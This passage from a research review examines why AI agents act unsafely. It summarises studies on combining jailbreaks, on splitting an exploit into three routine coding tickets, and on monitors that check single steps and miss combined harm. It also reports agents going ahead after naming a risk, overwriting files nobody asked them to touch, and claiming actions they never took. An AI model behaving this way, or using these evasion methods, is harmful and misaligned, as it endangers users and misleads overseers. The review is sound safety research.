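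Some of this drift may be carelessness. Several models bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Choosing stocks is also very different from leaking patient records. A company should still be wary of letting a cheap agent start a job and a better one finish it, since the better agent may adopt the cheap one's mistakes.

### Four turns or ten

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, report results that appear to strongly support the length hypothesis. They tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools, and a language model judged 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. The unsafe rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the 16 kinds of risk, "long-horizon instability" had an unsafe rate of 71.5% and "objective drift" 67.7%, both well above the overall average.

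No run in the main experiment lasted longer than four turns. "Long-horizon instability" refers to the kind of failure a scenario was meant to provoke, in which small errors build up, not to the scenario's length. Each kind of risk also had its own scenarios, and some groups of scenarios may have been harder than others, so the main results can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

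A smaller experiment by Jia and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. They ran the same 180 scenarios on five models with limits of four and ten turns. The overall unsafe rate rose from 43.3% with the four-turn limit to 49.4% with the ten-turn limit. In the scenarios for long-horizon instability, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, a difference of only six scenarios out of 35. In those for objective drift, it stayed at 62.9%.

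Using the same scenarios controls for their difficulty, but ten turns give the agent more chances to fail than four. In every turn, another model played a user who pressed the agent to go ahead. If each turn carried the same risk, a rate of 43.3% over four turns would rise to about 76% over ten, and the rate for long-horizon instability would be about 92%. The observed rates over ten turns were well below both.

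The length hypothesis requires the risk per step to rise, and these results give no sign that it did. They don't prove that agents became safer from turn to turn either, because some runs ended early, and the agents most likely to fail in a given scenario may already have done so by turn four.

### Would short tests have found these failures?

Short tests would have found many of these failures. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs, and in 93 of them the agent first acted unsafely within two turns. In Gamage's experiment, Mistral Large 3 already broke the ban on bullet points in 27% of trials at turn 5, so a short test would have shown that the model didn't follow the rule reliably, though not how unreliable it would become. For the requests that Sun and colleagues used, a test at the start of a session would have made the agents look more dangerous than they were later.

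The failures caused by summaries are the clearest exception. A test that ended before the first summary would have recorded no violations by any of Chen's seven models. But testers can find this problem without a long job by triggering a summary after a few thousand tokens. They can also find inherited drift without one, by giving an agent the history of another agent that has already gone wrong. In both cases, varying what the history contains is more useful than varying its length.

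These experiments are all shorter than the work agents now do. The studies of drift and ordinary work covered a few dozen steps or tasks, and none of the studies included GPT-6 Astra. According to 2025 figures that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, the best agents completed fewer than 10% of tasks that would take a person more than about four hours, but the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

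A better test would make the request to share Atlas at several points in a real day-long job. At each point, testers would record whether the rule was still in the agent's context and how well the agent was doing its other work. The results would support the length hypothesis if the agent shared the folder more often late in the day, even though the rule was still in its context and its other work was as good as in the morning.

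## Does safe behavior carry over to tasks and combinations not seen in training?

An agent can break a rule on a new kind of task even when the task is short and the agent can see the rule. The transfer hypothesis predicts such failures. For example, an agent that wouldn't email the Atlas folder might copy it to a shared drive during a backup. The agent has made backups, used shared drives and followed rules about patient records before, but perhaps never all at once. The hypothesis treats safety as a case of compositional generalization, in which the rule is one of the parts the agent has to combine.

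### Abilities that safety training doesn't reach

Language models learn first from an enormous variety of text, then from a much smaller set of examples that teach them to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) pointed out that models can therefore handle some inputs that their safety training never covered, and called this problem mismatched generalization. Its clearest example was a harmful request written in an unusual encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding and sometimes complied, probably because its safety training contained nothing like it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the same request, so it gave no harmful answer.

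Wei and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safety training, on 32 harmful prompts from the companies' red-teaming. Against GPT-4, three simple jailbreaks, each used alone, worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of the prompts. Combining the three worked on 56%, and adding several more techniques raised this to 94%.

The combination of three techniques succeeded against GPT-4 on 56% of the prompts, which doesn't show that GPT-4 was especially weak against combinations. If the techniques had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 61%. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the same combination succeeded on 66% of the prompts, compared with the 48% expected if the techniques had worked independently. For either model, someone who tested each technique alone would have badly underestimated the risk.

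Training against one kind of attack also gave little protection against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but some other technique worked for each of the 32 prompts.

The success rates from 2023 don't apply to current systems, because developers now train against many known attacks and often put separate filters around a model. Disguising a risk also seems to work less well than it did. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as agents in risky situations, some of them rewritten to make the risk harder to see. The leading models acted unsafely in 9 to 32% of the disguised situations, and were safer in those than in the originals. Less capable open-weight models acted unsafely in 68 to 82% of the disguised situations. The comparison with jailbreaks is loose, because the users in these situations had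 no harmful intent.

### From refusing in words to refusing in action

Safety training can also have gaps that don't involve encodings. Most safety training and testing covers what a model writes in a conversation, but an agent causes harm through tool calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for ordinary chat and others for an agent with tools. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or entering "skip approval" where the tool required an approval number. The table gives the results for prompts that put no added pressure on the agent.

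| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Unsafe tool calls, only requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last two columns are close, so a refusal in chat was not good evidence of safe action. If it had been, the last column would be near zero. For Qwen3, knowing that the model had refused a request in chat lowered the estimated risk of an unsafe call by only 2 percentage points.

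Command R used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low figures don't mean that it chose its actions carefully.

These results support the transfer hypothesis, but they have the same weakness as the earlier comparison between a browser agent and a chat model. Gupta and colleagues rewrote the requests so that the agent versions named particular tools, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. Their agents also made only one decision, and all five models are open-weight and date from 2025 or earlier.

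A system prompt that stressed safety corrected part of the failure. It lowered Gemma's rate of unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, and Qwen3's from 63% to 39%. The models could evidently apply their training to tool calls more often than they did by default.

*Mind the GAP* reports that all six models it tested sometimes refused a request in their text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response. This happened 219 times even with system prompts that stressed safety. A model that writes a refusal has presumably recognized the harm, so a failure to connect facts is an unlikely explanation.

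To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues examined a pattern in the models' hidden states that earlier research had linked to refusals in chat. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Those scores don't show whether measuring the pattern improves predictions once we know which requests cause trouble for models in general.

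Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, and 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. It worked mostly by stopping the models from using a tool at all, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The pattern therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts. Removing it made Qwen3 and Gemma refuse more often in chat, so it doesn't simply switch refusal on.

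### How sharply the right action changes

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety training fails to carry over to new tasks partly because safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way than ordinary competence does. If they are right, covering more tasks in safety training may not fully fix the problem.

An agent that ignores safety can handle every request to share a folder with the contractor in the same way, changing only the folder's name. An agent that follows the rule about patient records has to share a folder of lunch menus but refuse to share Atlas, even though the two requests are almost identical.

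The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the right action can change as the task changes. It is the largest value, across all pairs of tasks, of the difference between their right actions divided by the difference between the tasks. If the constant is low, an agent that has learned one task can safely act similarly on a similar task, but if it is high, the similar task may need a very different action.

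Slutzky and colleagues proved their theorem for a standard problem in control engineering, not for language models. A machine's state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Its next state depends on the current state, the controller's action and an outside disturbance, through a fixed matrix for each. The task specifies how much each kind of deviation from the target state matters. The "unsafe" controller is the best one for random disturbances that average out to zero. The "safe" one does as well as possible against the worst disturbances of a given total size. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the rule that turns a task into a controller, then

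L(safe) ≥ α³ / (a(2 + 4b²r)) × L(unsafe)

Here a measures how strongly the machine's state carries over from one moment to the next, b how strongly actions affect it, and r how lightly actions are penalized. The factor α is at most 1, and is largest when the part of the machine that changes most slowly by itself is also the easiest to control, with the lightest penalty on actions.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The machine must settle down quickly enough when left alone. The matrices must be symmetric and give the same product in any order, so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. The part of the machine that determines α must retain some of its state from one step to the next and be exposed to disturbances. The theorem also compares only controllers that are perfect on the training tasks, so poor training can't explain the difference.

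The formula doesn't always guarantee that safe behavior is harder to learn than unsafe behavior. In one set of simulations, Slutzky and colleagues used b = 0.5, r = 1 and α = 0.9. If a is 0.05, the formula guarantees that the safe controller's constant is at least 4.9 times the unsafe one's. If a is 0.35, it guarantees only 0.7 times, so safe behavior could be easier to learn. When the researchers estimated the constants directly, the safe one was consistently larger, even where the guaranteed ratio was below one or the assumptions didn't hold.

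A high Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that an agent will generalize badly. The constant describes the steepest change anywhere, and the tasks an agent meets may lie elsewhere. Slutzky and colleagues rely on other research for the link between the constant and generalization. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble with safety on new tasks, but experiments are needed to measure how much trouble a language model has.

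### Learning from a safe teacher

In the experiments, the researchers trained student networks to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then tested them on held-out tasks. The first experiment used the control problem itself. The safe teacher's student fit its training tasks more closely than the other student did, but its error on the held-out tasks was about 90 times as large.

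They repeated the comparison with a simulated quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) and with a language-model agent that handled customer records. The table's errors on training tasks come from new runs of those tasks.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
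| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The quadcopter errors are smaller than they look because they are squared differences between the student's and teacher's actions, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 means the student's actions were typically off by about 12%, compared with 5% for the student of the unsafe teacher. The table also doesn't show how often the quadcopter entered a banned zone.

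The customer-records experiment is closer to Atlas. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the student was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is tiny for an agent. The student trained on 24 of the 30 kinds of task, which included creating an account with a given name and phone number. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data and before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from the teacher's behavior.

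Both students did about equally well on familiar tasks, so the safe teacher's behavior was not simply harder to imitate. On new tasks, however, the error rose by about 9 percentage points for the safe teacher's student and by about 1 point for the other student.

But the error is the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's, not the percentage that were unsafe. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 324 more actions than the unsafe teacher's, about 12% of its total, and most of these were presumably warnings. Mismatched warnings alone could therefore account for nearly all of the extra error. Some students may have failed to warn the user, while others may have given a good warning in different words, which also counts as an error. A count of missing warnings would have been more informative.

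The experiments also tested only imitation, and a different training method may do better. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write plans for robots. After imitation, 10% of its plans for new problems broke a safety constraint, and reinforcement learning then lowered this to 4%. But the new problems came from the same domain as the training problems, so they are a milder test than a new kind of task. A company would also normally tell its agent the rules instead of leaving it to guess them from examples.

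If Slutzky and colleagues are right, testers should look for trouble where a small change in the request reverses the right action. Shang and colleagues built 408 pairs of scenarios that almost exactly fit this description. Both scenarios in a pair have the same goal, but the agent can safely do what the user asks in only one of them. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, acted unsafely in 2 to 3% of the scenarios that had a safe way to comply and in 30 to 40% of those that had none. An agent that always did as it was told would act unsafely in almost none of the first group and almost all of the second. The leading models therefore adjusted to the difference more often than not, but failed to do so in about a third of the scenarios with no safe way to comply.

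The theory predicts failures there, but a general eagerness to complete tasks would also cause them there. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these situations resemble the models' training data, so the pairs can't show that unfamiliarity is the cause.

### Knowing that an action is risky and doing it anyway

The transfer hypothesis assumes that an agent has the relevant safety knowledge but doesn't apply it to the task at hand. The best-known evidence for this gap comes from three tests by Tang and colleagues. The models nearly always recognized a risk described in the abstract, recognized it less often when shown a recorded run (60.3 to 88.4% of cases, depending on the model), and seldom acted safely when placed in that situation themselves.

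The scoring exaggerates the gap. Every run was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would get a perfect score on the first two tests. And an action passed the third test only if it got the top score on a four-point safety scale. Still, scoring alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 98% to below 26%.

The drop could occur because an agent fails to combine its general knowledge with the details of the case, and so doesn't recognize that a particular command deletes files the user needs. Or the agent might recognize this and run the command anyway. Models scored lower on the test that showed them the run, which suggests that they sometimes failed to combine knowledge with details. But for most models, the further drop when they had to act was much larger.

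Results from changing the prompt also suggest that agents fail to act on knowledge they have. When Tang and colleagues added general safety guidelines, GPT-4o's score on the third test rose from 9.1% to 53.6%, and the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 15.6% to 69.2%, even though such guidelines don't tell an agent what is in a folder or what a command will delete. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) similarly reports that agents become substantially safer when their instructions explicitly allow them to quit a task.

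Neither result settles the matter, because a cautious agent stops more often whether or not it understands the danger, and a reminder might also prompt an agent to work out consequences it would otherwise have missed. Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 4.9% to 16.5%, so for some models a reminder was far from enough.

### What newer models do when they notice a risk

Shang and colleagues separated the two causes more directly. They stopped recorded runs just before a risky decision and had each model write a short thought and then its next action. A panel of three of the tested models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged whether the thought recognized the risk and whether the action was safe. Replacing any judge made by the same developer as the model being scored changed the share of actions rated safe by at most 2 percentage points.

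In scenarios with no safe way to comply, the five leading models recognized the risk 62 to 79% of the time. The reported figures imply that these models acted unsafely in about 13 to 22% of the cases where they recognized the risk, compared with 66 to 80% of the cases where they did not. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, acted unsafely in more than half of the cases where it recognized the risk.

The gap that Tang and colleagues found still exists, but it seems to have narrowed in the best models. In four of the five, most unsafe actions came after the model had failed to recognize the risk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which had named the risk before about half of its unsafe actions. Missed risks are the failures that the chaining hypothesis might explain, so the hypothesis could matter more for current agents than for those of 2024.

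The judgments about recognition are the least reliable part of the study. In a check, the judges agreed with people on 68% of the examples, compared with 79% for the safety of actions. A model may also notice a risk without mentioning it. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 warned the user in only 48% of cases, but acted unsafely in just 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user far more often, in 80% of cases, but acted unsafely almost as often, in 18%. The unsafe runs include some in which the agent warned the user and then went ahead, or warned the user only afterward.

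Agents also sometimes miss a risk for reasons other than failing to connect facts. In one of Shang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to check a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers for sensitive data, then send it to a marketing agency. Eight of nine models didn't send it. In a second version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and says they will be unavailable. All nine models sent the file, and most now described it as standard contact information, although its contents were the same.

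In the first version, the models connected those contents with privacy rules, so they didn't lack the ability. In the second, the user supplied a harmless label and most of the models accepted it. One could also argue that the user had the right to approve the transfer, which would make sending the file a reasonable mistake.

The same thing happened in other scenarios. When Shang and colleagues made it impossible for a person to step in, 45 of 86 decisions that had been safe became unsafe. When they increased the number of people or files affected, 14 of 78 did. Some decisions would have changed by chance if the researchers had rerun the same scenario, but probably not half of them. An agent's good behavior under supervision may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

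The chaining hypothesis also predicts that agents will act less safely when they don't write down their reasoning. On a smaller set of scenarios, Shang and colleagues asked four models for only an action, with no written reasoning. Where there was no safe way to comply, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 25% to 37% for GPT-5.4 and from 69% to 83% for Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed at 71% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety-tuned model, and fell from 31% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

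With about 75 scenarios per condition, the change for GPT-5.4 is only nine decisions. Some of the models may also have done hidden reasoning before answering. The result fits the hypothesis for two of the four models, but to show that a missing link caused a given failure, researchers would have to supply the link and check whether the agent then acts safely.

### Better models still skip steps

The kinds of mistakes agents make may change as models improve, so a forecast based on one generation could lead testers to look for the wrong mistakes in the next. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mistakes six models made in 580 office scenarios, such as scheduling meetings and handling customers' orders. Most scenarios test whether an agent does its job correctly rather than whether it does harm. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which makes one of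 the three agent platforms in the study, but the results differed little between platforms.

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models mostly fail by omitting a required tool call, whereas weaker ones call the wrong tool or repeat a call that isn't working. Omitted calls made up 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures and 46 to 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but only 36 to 39% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern, since it was among the weakest models overall but 55 to 56% of its failures were omissions.

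These are also shares of each model's failures, and the stronger models failed less often. If the categories cover all failed scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 left out a required call in about 12% of scenarios and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 13%. Claude made wrong or repeated calls in about 10% of scenarios and DeepSeek in about 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in their overall failure rates.

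Scenarios with more steps were harder. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82% of scenarios right when they took one round of tool calls and 51% when they took seven. If each round independently had an 82% chance of success, all seven would succeed only 26% of the time, so the drop is not evidence that the agent gets worse as it goes along.

Skipping a step is often harmless, but sometimes the step is a safety check. Naik and colleagues give examples such as booking a meeting without looking for conflicts and canceling an order before checking whether the customer is eligible. Atlas would make a similar mistake if it shared the folder without opening it. It would not learn that the folder held patient records, so being better at combining facts would not help.

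Software around the model can catch some of these omissions. Naik and colleagues had a second model check each proposed tool call for skipped steps, invalid details and pointless calls. With this review, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt hardly helped the strongest models, although Tang and colleagues got large gains with older ones.

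Ordinary tests can easily miss that an agent skipped a check. If the folder in the test is harmless, an agent that shares it without looking inside gets the same result as one that looked first. Testers would have to inspect the tool calls as well as the outcome, or use folders whose names give no hint of what they contain.

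## Do agents notice harm that arises only from several steps together?

An agent can also break a rule without taking any step that looks wrong. During the office move, it might copy the Atlas folder into a shared folder called "Boxes", which is fine because the files stay inside the company. An hour later it might share "Boxes" with the moving firm, which would be fine if the folder held only packing lists. Together, the two steps send the patient records in the Atlas folder out of the company.

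The agent may have both steps in its context but fail to work out their combined effect, which is the failure the chaining hypothesis predicts. It may no longer have the first step in its context when it takes the second, as when a summary drops a rule. Or it may work out the combined effect and go ahead anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these causes if they only count harmful outcomes.

### Why checking single steps is not enough

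A check that sees only single steps must either miss harm that arises from several steps together or block harmless work. Suppose an office has one projector, and an assistant may promise it for Friday at three to Mei or to Omar, but not to both. A supervisor who sees each promise with no record of the other has no reason to reject either. The supervisor can rule out a double booking only by rejecting one of the two promises every time, even when nobody else wants the projector.

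*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two AI agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the proof to one rule, "if p and q, then r", where neither p nor q produces r alone. Spera, who has a provisional patent on related methods, acknowledges that security researchers have studied the problem for decades.

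The proof concerns what the checker can see, not how well it reasons. Even a perfect reasoner would miss the double booking if it saw only one promise at a time, so missing it is not evidence about the limits of transformers. A supervisor who kept a list of promises would catch the double booking.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compared checks with and without such a record on 72 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. Of these runs, 38 ended in a violation, such as emailing confidential data. A language model that judged each step without memory caught 20 of the 38. When it was shown the three most recent actions, it caught 22, but its false alarms rose from 38% to 47% of the safe runs. A program that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used caught 36 and raised false alarms in 12% of the safe runs.

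The comparison favors the program, because it applies largely the same rules that were used to label runs as violations. The rules also couldn't account for an email's contents, so a properly cleaned summary could be wrongly labeled a leak.

### Three routine tickets

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tests whether coding agents notice when routine programming jobs add up to a security hole. It has 199 chains of three tickets (short written work requests). The attacker writes the tickets, and the agent sees nothing openly harmful in them. The hole exists only after all three changes are made. An automatic test then attacks the finished software to see if it is exploitable, so no person or model has to judge the result.

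Nine production coding agents built exploitable software in 53 to 86% of the chains. They refused only twice across all runs, both times on the same chain. These rates don't show how often ordinary tickets lead to vulnerabilities, because Steinberg and Gal kept only chains that they had already shown could produce one.

Four of the agents also received each chain as a single request and, separately, as three tickets in one continuous session. The table shows how often each agent's software was exploitable.

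| Agent | Three tickets, new session each time | Three tickets, one session | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 86% | 63% | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 62% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 43% | 2% |

The Claude models refused 78 to 89% of the single requests, while the GPT models mostly wrote a secure version. But the single request also described how the finished software should behave, so the agents didn't have to infer the combined result of the steps. In one refusal, the agent objected that the request explicitly asked for a vulnerability. The comparison shows that agents respond to a harmful result when the request states it, but not whether they were unable to work it out from the tickets. Their behavior on the tickets could also be a case of mismatched generalization, if safety training mostly covers openly harmful requests.

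Chat models show a similar contrast. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) found that 15 models generally refused harmful requests that were stated outright. The models refused the same requests less often when they had to infer them, even though they were good at inferring harmless ones.

The continuous session tests whether the agents failed because they lacked context from the earlier steps. In the main experiment, they could read the code from earlier tickets but didn't remember the conversation. Steinberg and Gal conclude that memory closed about half of the gap between tickets and single requests, but by their own figures it closed only about a third for GPT 5.3, a quarter for Sonnet, a fifth for Opus and 4% for GPT 5.4. Missing context explains some of the failures but probably not most of them. The outcomes don't distinguish between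 the other two causes because they don't show whether an agent noticed the hole.

Steinberg and Gal also had ten models review the combined changes from all three tickets, so that no step was missing. On average, the reviewers approved about 25% of the changes that the automatic test had shown to be exploitable. When they could also read the rest of the code, they approved 16%. Five reviewers were then told to act as attackers and try to write a working exploit, and they approved only 3 to 18%. Sonnet 4.6's approval rate fell from 22% to 3% on identical changes.

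Sonnet was evidently able to work out the joint result in most of the cases it had missed, but didn't do so during an ordinary review. So besides being unable to infer the harm or ignoring it, a model may be able to infer it but not do so unless something prompts it.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Steinberg and Gal chose the chains partly because they got past ordinary reviewers, which makes the ordinary instructions look worse. A reviewer that looks for attacks may also reject sound code. Steinberg and Gal measured this only for a small open-weight model, which rejected 4.6% of 608 genuine changes to public software.

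### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do damage during a task that nobody designed as an attack. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, gave four agents 150 benign computing tasks, each with one hidden test for whether the agent had done the job and another for whether it had caused a particular kind of harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that added the contents of one file to another and could run again without adding them twice. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had never asked it to change.

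On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without causing the harm, so a test that checked only for completion would have missed most of the harm. The highest rate of safe completion was 44.7%, by GPT-5.6 Sol.

For each task, a model reworded a harmless request up to five times, until a weaker agent did the job and caused harm. Because the tasks are not a sample of ordinary work, the results show that stronger agents also cause harm in these situations, but not how often agents cause harm in general. People reviewed 25 of the tasks and judged 21 to be valid.

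The benchmark is also weak evidence about harm that arises only from several steps together, because a single command empties the file. Anyone who compared that command with the user's request could object to it, so a check on each step might have caught the harm even though a test of the finished job did not. The harm test examines only the final state of the files, so it can't show whether the agent overlooked the damage or accepted it.

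Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" when the agent gets the right result but violates proper procedure. They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 judged every run on six criteria, including whether the agent had followed company policy, reported data accurately and done what it said it had done.

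Depending on the model and setting, 27 to 78% of successful runs failed at least one criterion. GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58% when only clean runs counted. The share of retail tasks it completed on all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%, the best result of any model. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94%, but this check can't reveal violations the judge missed.

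Many of these violations, such as an invented flight detail, are visible in a single message. Others appear only when someone compares steps. For example, GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something and then never made the tool call. The agents' instructions included the company policy, so a missing rule probably doesn't explain the violations. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal errors in an agent's reasoning, so it can't show whether an agent failed to make the inference or decided to go ahead.

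### Supplying the missing link

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that comes much closer to separating the causes. Their agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague's email asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another describes the session as a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page on its own reveals the danger. The benchmark has 150 such combinations, and the website's log shows whether the agent made the booking.

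A harmless version of the task lowers the water to 32 °C. Two other versions keep the danger but add a sentence stating it explicitly, either in the colleague's email or in the user's instruction. The table's first three columns of figures show how often the agent carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Agent must combine the facts | Email states the conflict | User states the conflict | Harmless version completed |
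|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78% | 58% | 7% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 52% | 18% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 92% | 81% | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 47% | 28% | 2% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 4% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Adding a sentence to the email that stated the conflict prevented about two thirds of DeepSeek's harmful actions when the model reasoned first, but only about a quarter when it didn't. The same sentence in the user's instruction prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that agents don't fail only because they can't combine the facts, since stating the conflict in the email should then have prevented the harm too. An agent might take the colleague's remark as consent to the risk, but two people who reviewed a sample of these tasks almost never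 found it acceptable to go ahead.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could make the inference at all by showing them all of a task's pages at once and asking whether to proceed. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, they answered "stop" for 62 to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38 to 44% of the harmless ones. An inability to combine facts therefore plausibly explains the failure when these models don't reason, as the chaining hypothesis predicts, but explains it poorly when they do. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes a related failure outside agents, in which models understood a picture and its caption separately but skipped the step of connecting them.

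The failure also occurs outside safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with others, such as budgets, DeepSeek broke the new limits in 93% of tasks when it used reasoning and in every task when it didn't. But it may have treated budgets as flexible, since it often exceeded even those the user had stated.

### Noticing the danger and then losing it

When the reasoning models caused harm, they had often written down the conflict first, in at least 63% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful runs and 50% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this "a potential safety issue", but still confirmed the scan.

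The agent appears to have knowingly gone ahead, but it may have lost the information about the conflict by then. The software around the model kept the agent's visible replies and the three latest screenshots, but deleted its reasoning from earlier turns. An agent could notice the conflict while filling in the form and, a few clicks later, have neither that reasoning nor the email in its context.

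Zhou and colleagues replayed DeepSeek's runs up to the last page before the booking and asked the agent whether the booking should go ahead. With reasoning, it answered "stop" in 45% of the harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the current page, but in only 9 to 14% when it had read the fact in the earlier email. After answering "stop", the agent usually held back, but it confirmed the booking anyway in 14 of 66 cases.

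The earlier results of Shang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their models wrote a thought immediately before acting, so it was still available when they acted, and the leading models usually held back once they had named the risk. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Rerunning SEAM without deleting the earlier reasoning would test the explanation directly.

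Lost context can't explain all the failures, because DeepSeek with reasoning still made 39% of the harmful bookings when the fact was on the booking form. In a smaller pilot, putting both facts on one screen made almost no difference. The pilot included only cases in which the model could recognize the harm when asked, so the most likely explanation is again that the agent could make the inference but didn't use it while working. In the full benchmark, an instruction to check for conflicts before each action lowered DeepSeek's rate of harmful actions by about 22 percentage points, with or without reasoning.

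Some models knowingly choose harmful actions. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models single decisions between a harmful option that served a business goal and a safer one. It reports that the models judged the harm much as people did, yet many still chose the harmful option. These decisions did not require remembering earlier steps, so lost context does not explain the harmful choices.

The leading commercial models did far better on SEAM. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions and named the risk in 90% of the harmful tasks, but it stopped without finishing 21% of the harmless ones. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 4% of the tasks at low effort and close to none at high effort. However, at high effort it also failed to finish 75% of the harmless tasks, so its low harm rate at that setting is poor evidence of safety.

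A forecast that agents will miss a danger split between two pages would have been right about the open-weight models but not the newer models. But SEAM's tasks take only 10 to 12 steps, and its dangers are mostly everyday ones, such as allergies and hot water. The Claude and GPT models that built exploitable software from routine tickets were older, and spotting the vulnerabilities took expert knowledge. We can't tell from these two benchmarks whether the newer models are better at combining steps or had an easier inference to make.

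## Can a model's internals show in advance which combinations it will get wrong?

A company with 100 folders and 20 rules has 2,000 pairs of a folder and a rule. Testers may know that an agent sometimes fails to connect a folder's contents with the rule about them, but they still have to find the pairs on which it fails. If they could calculate which pairs are risky from how the model represents each folder and each rule separately, they would need only 120 measurements. Lu and colleagues propose a way to do this, called Adversarial Concept Search. Other researchers have tried easier tasks, such as predicting whether a model's answer to a particular question is right.

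### Why overlapping concepts might interfere

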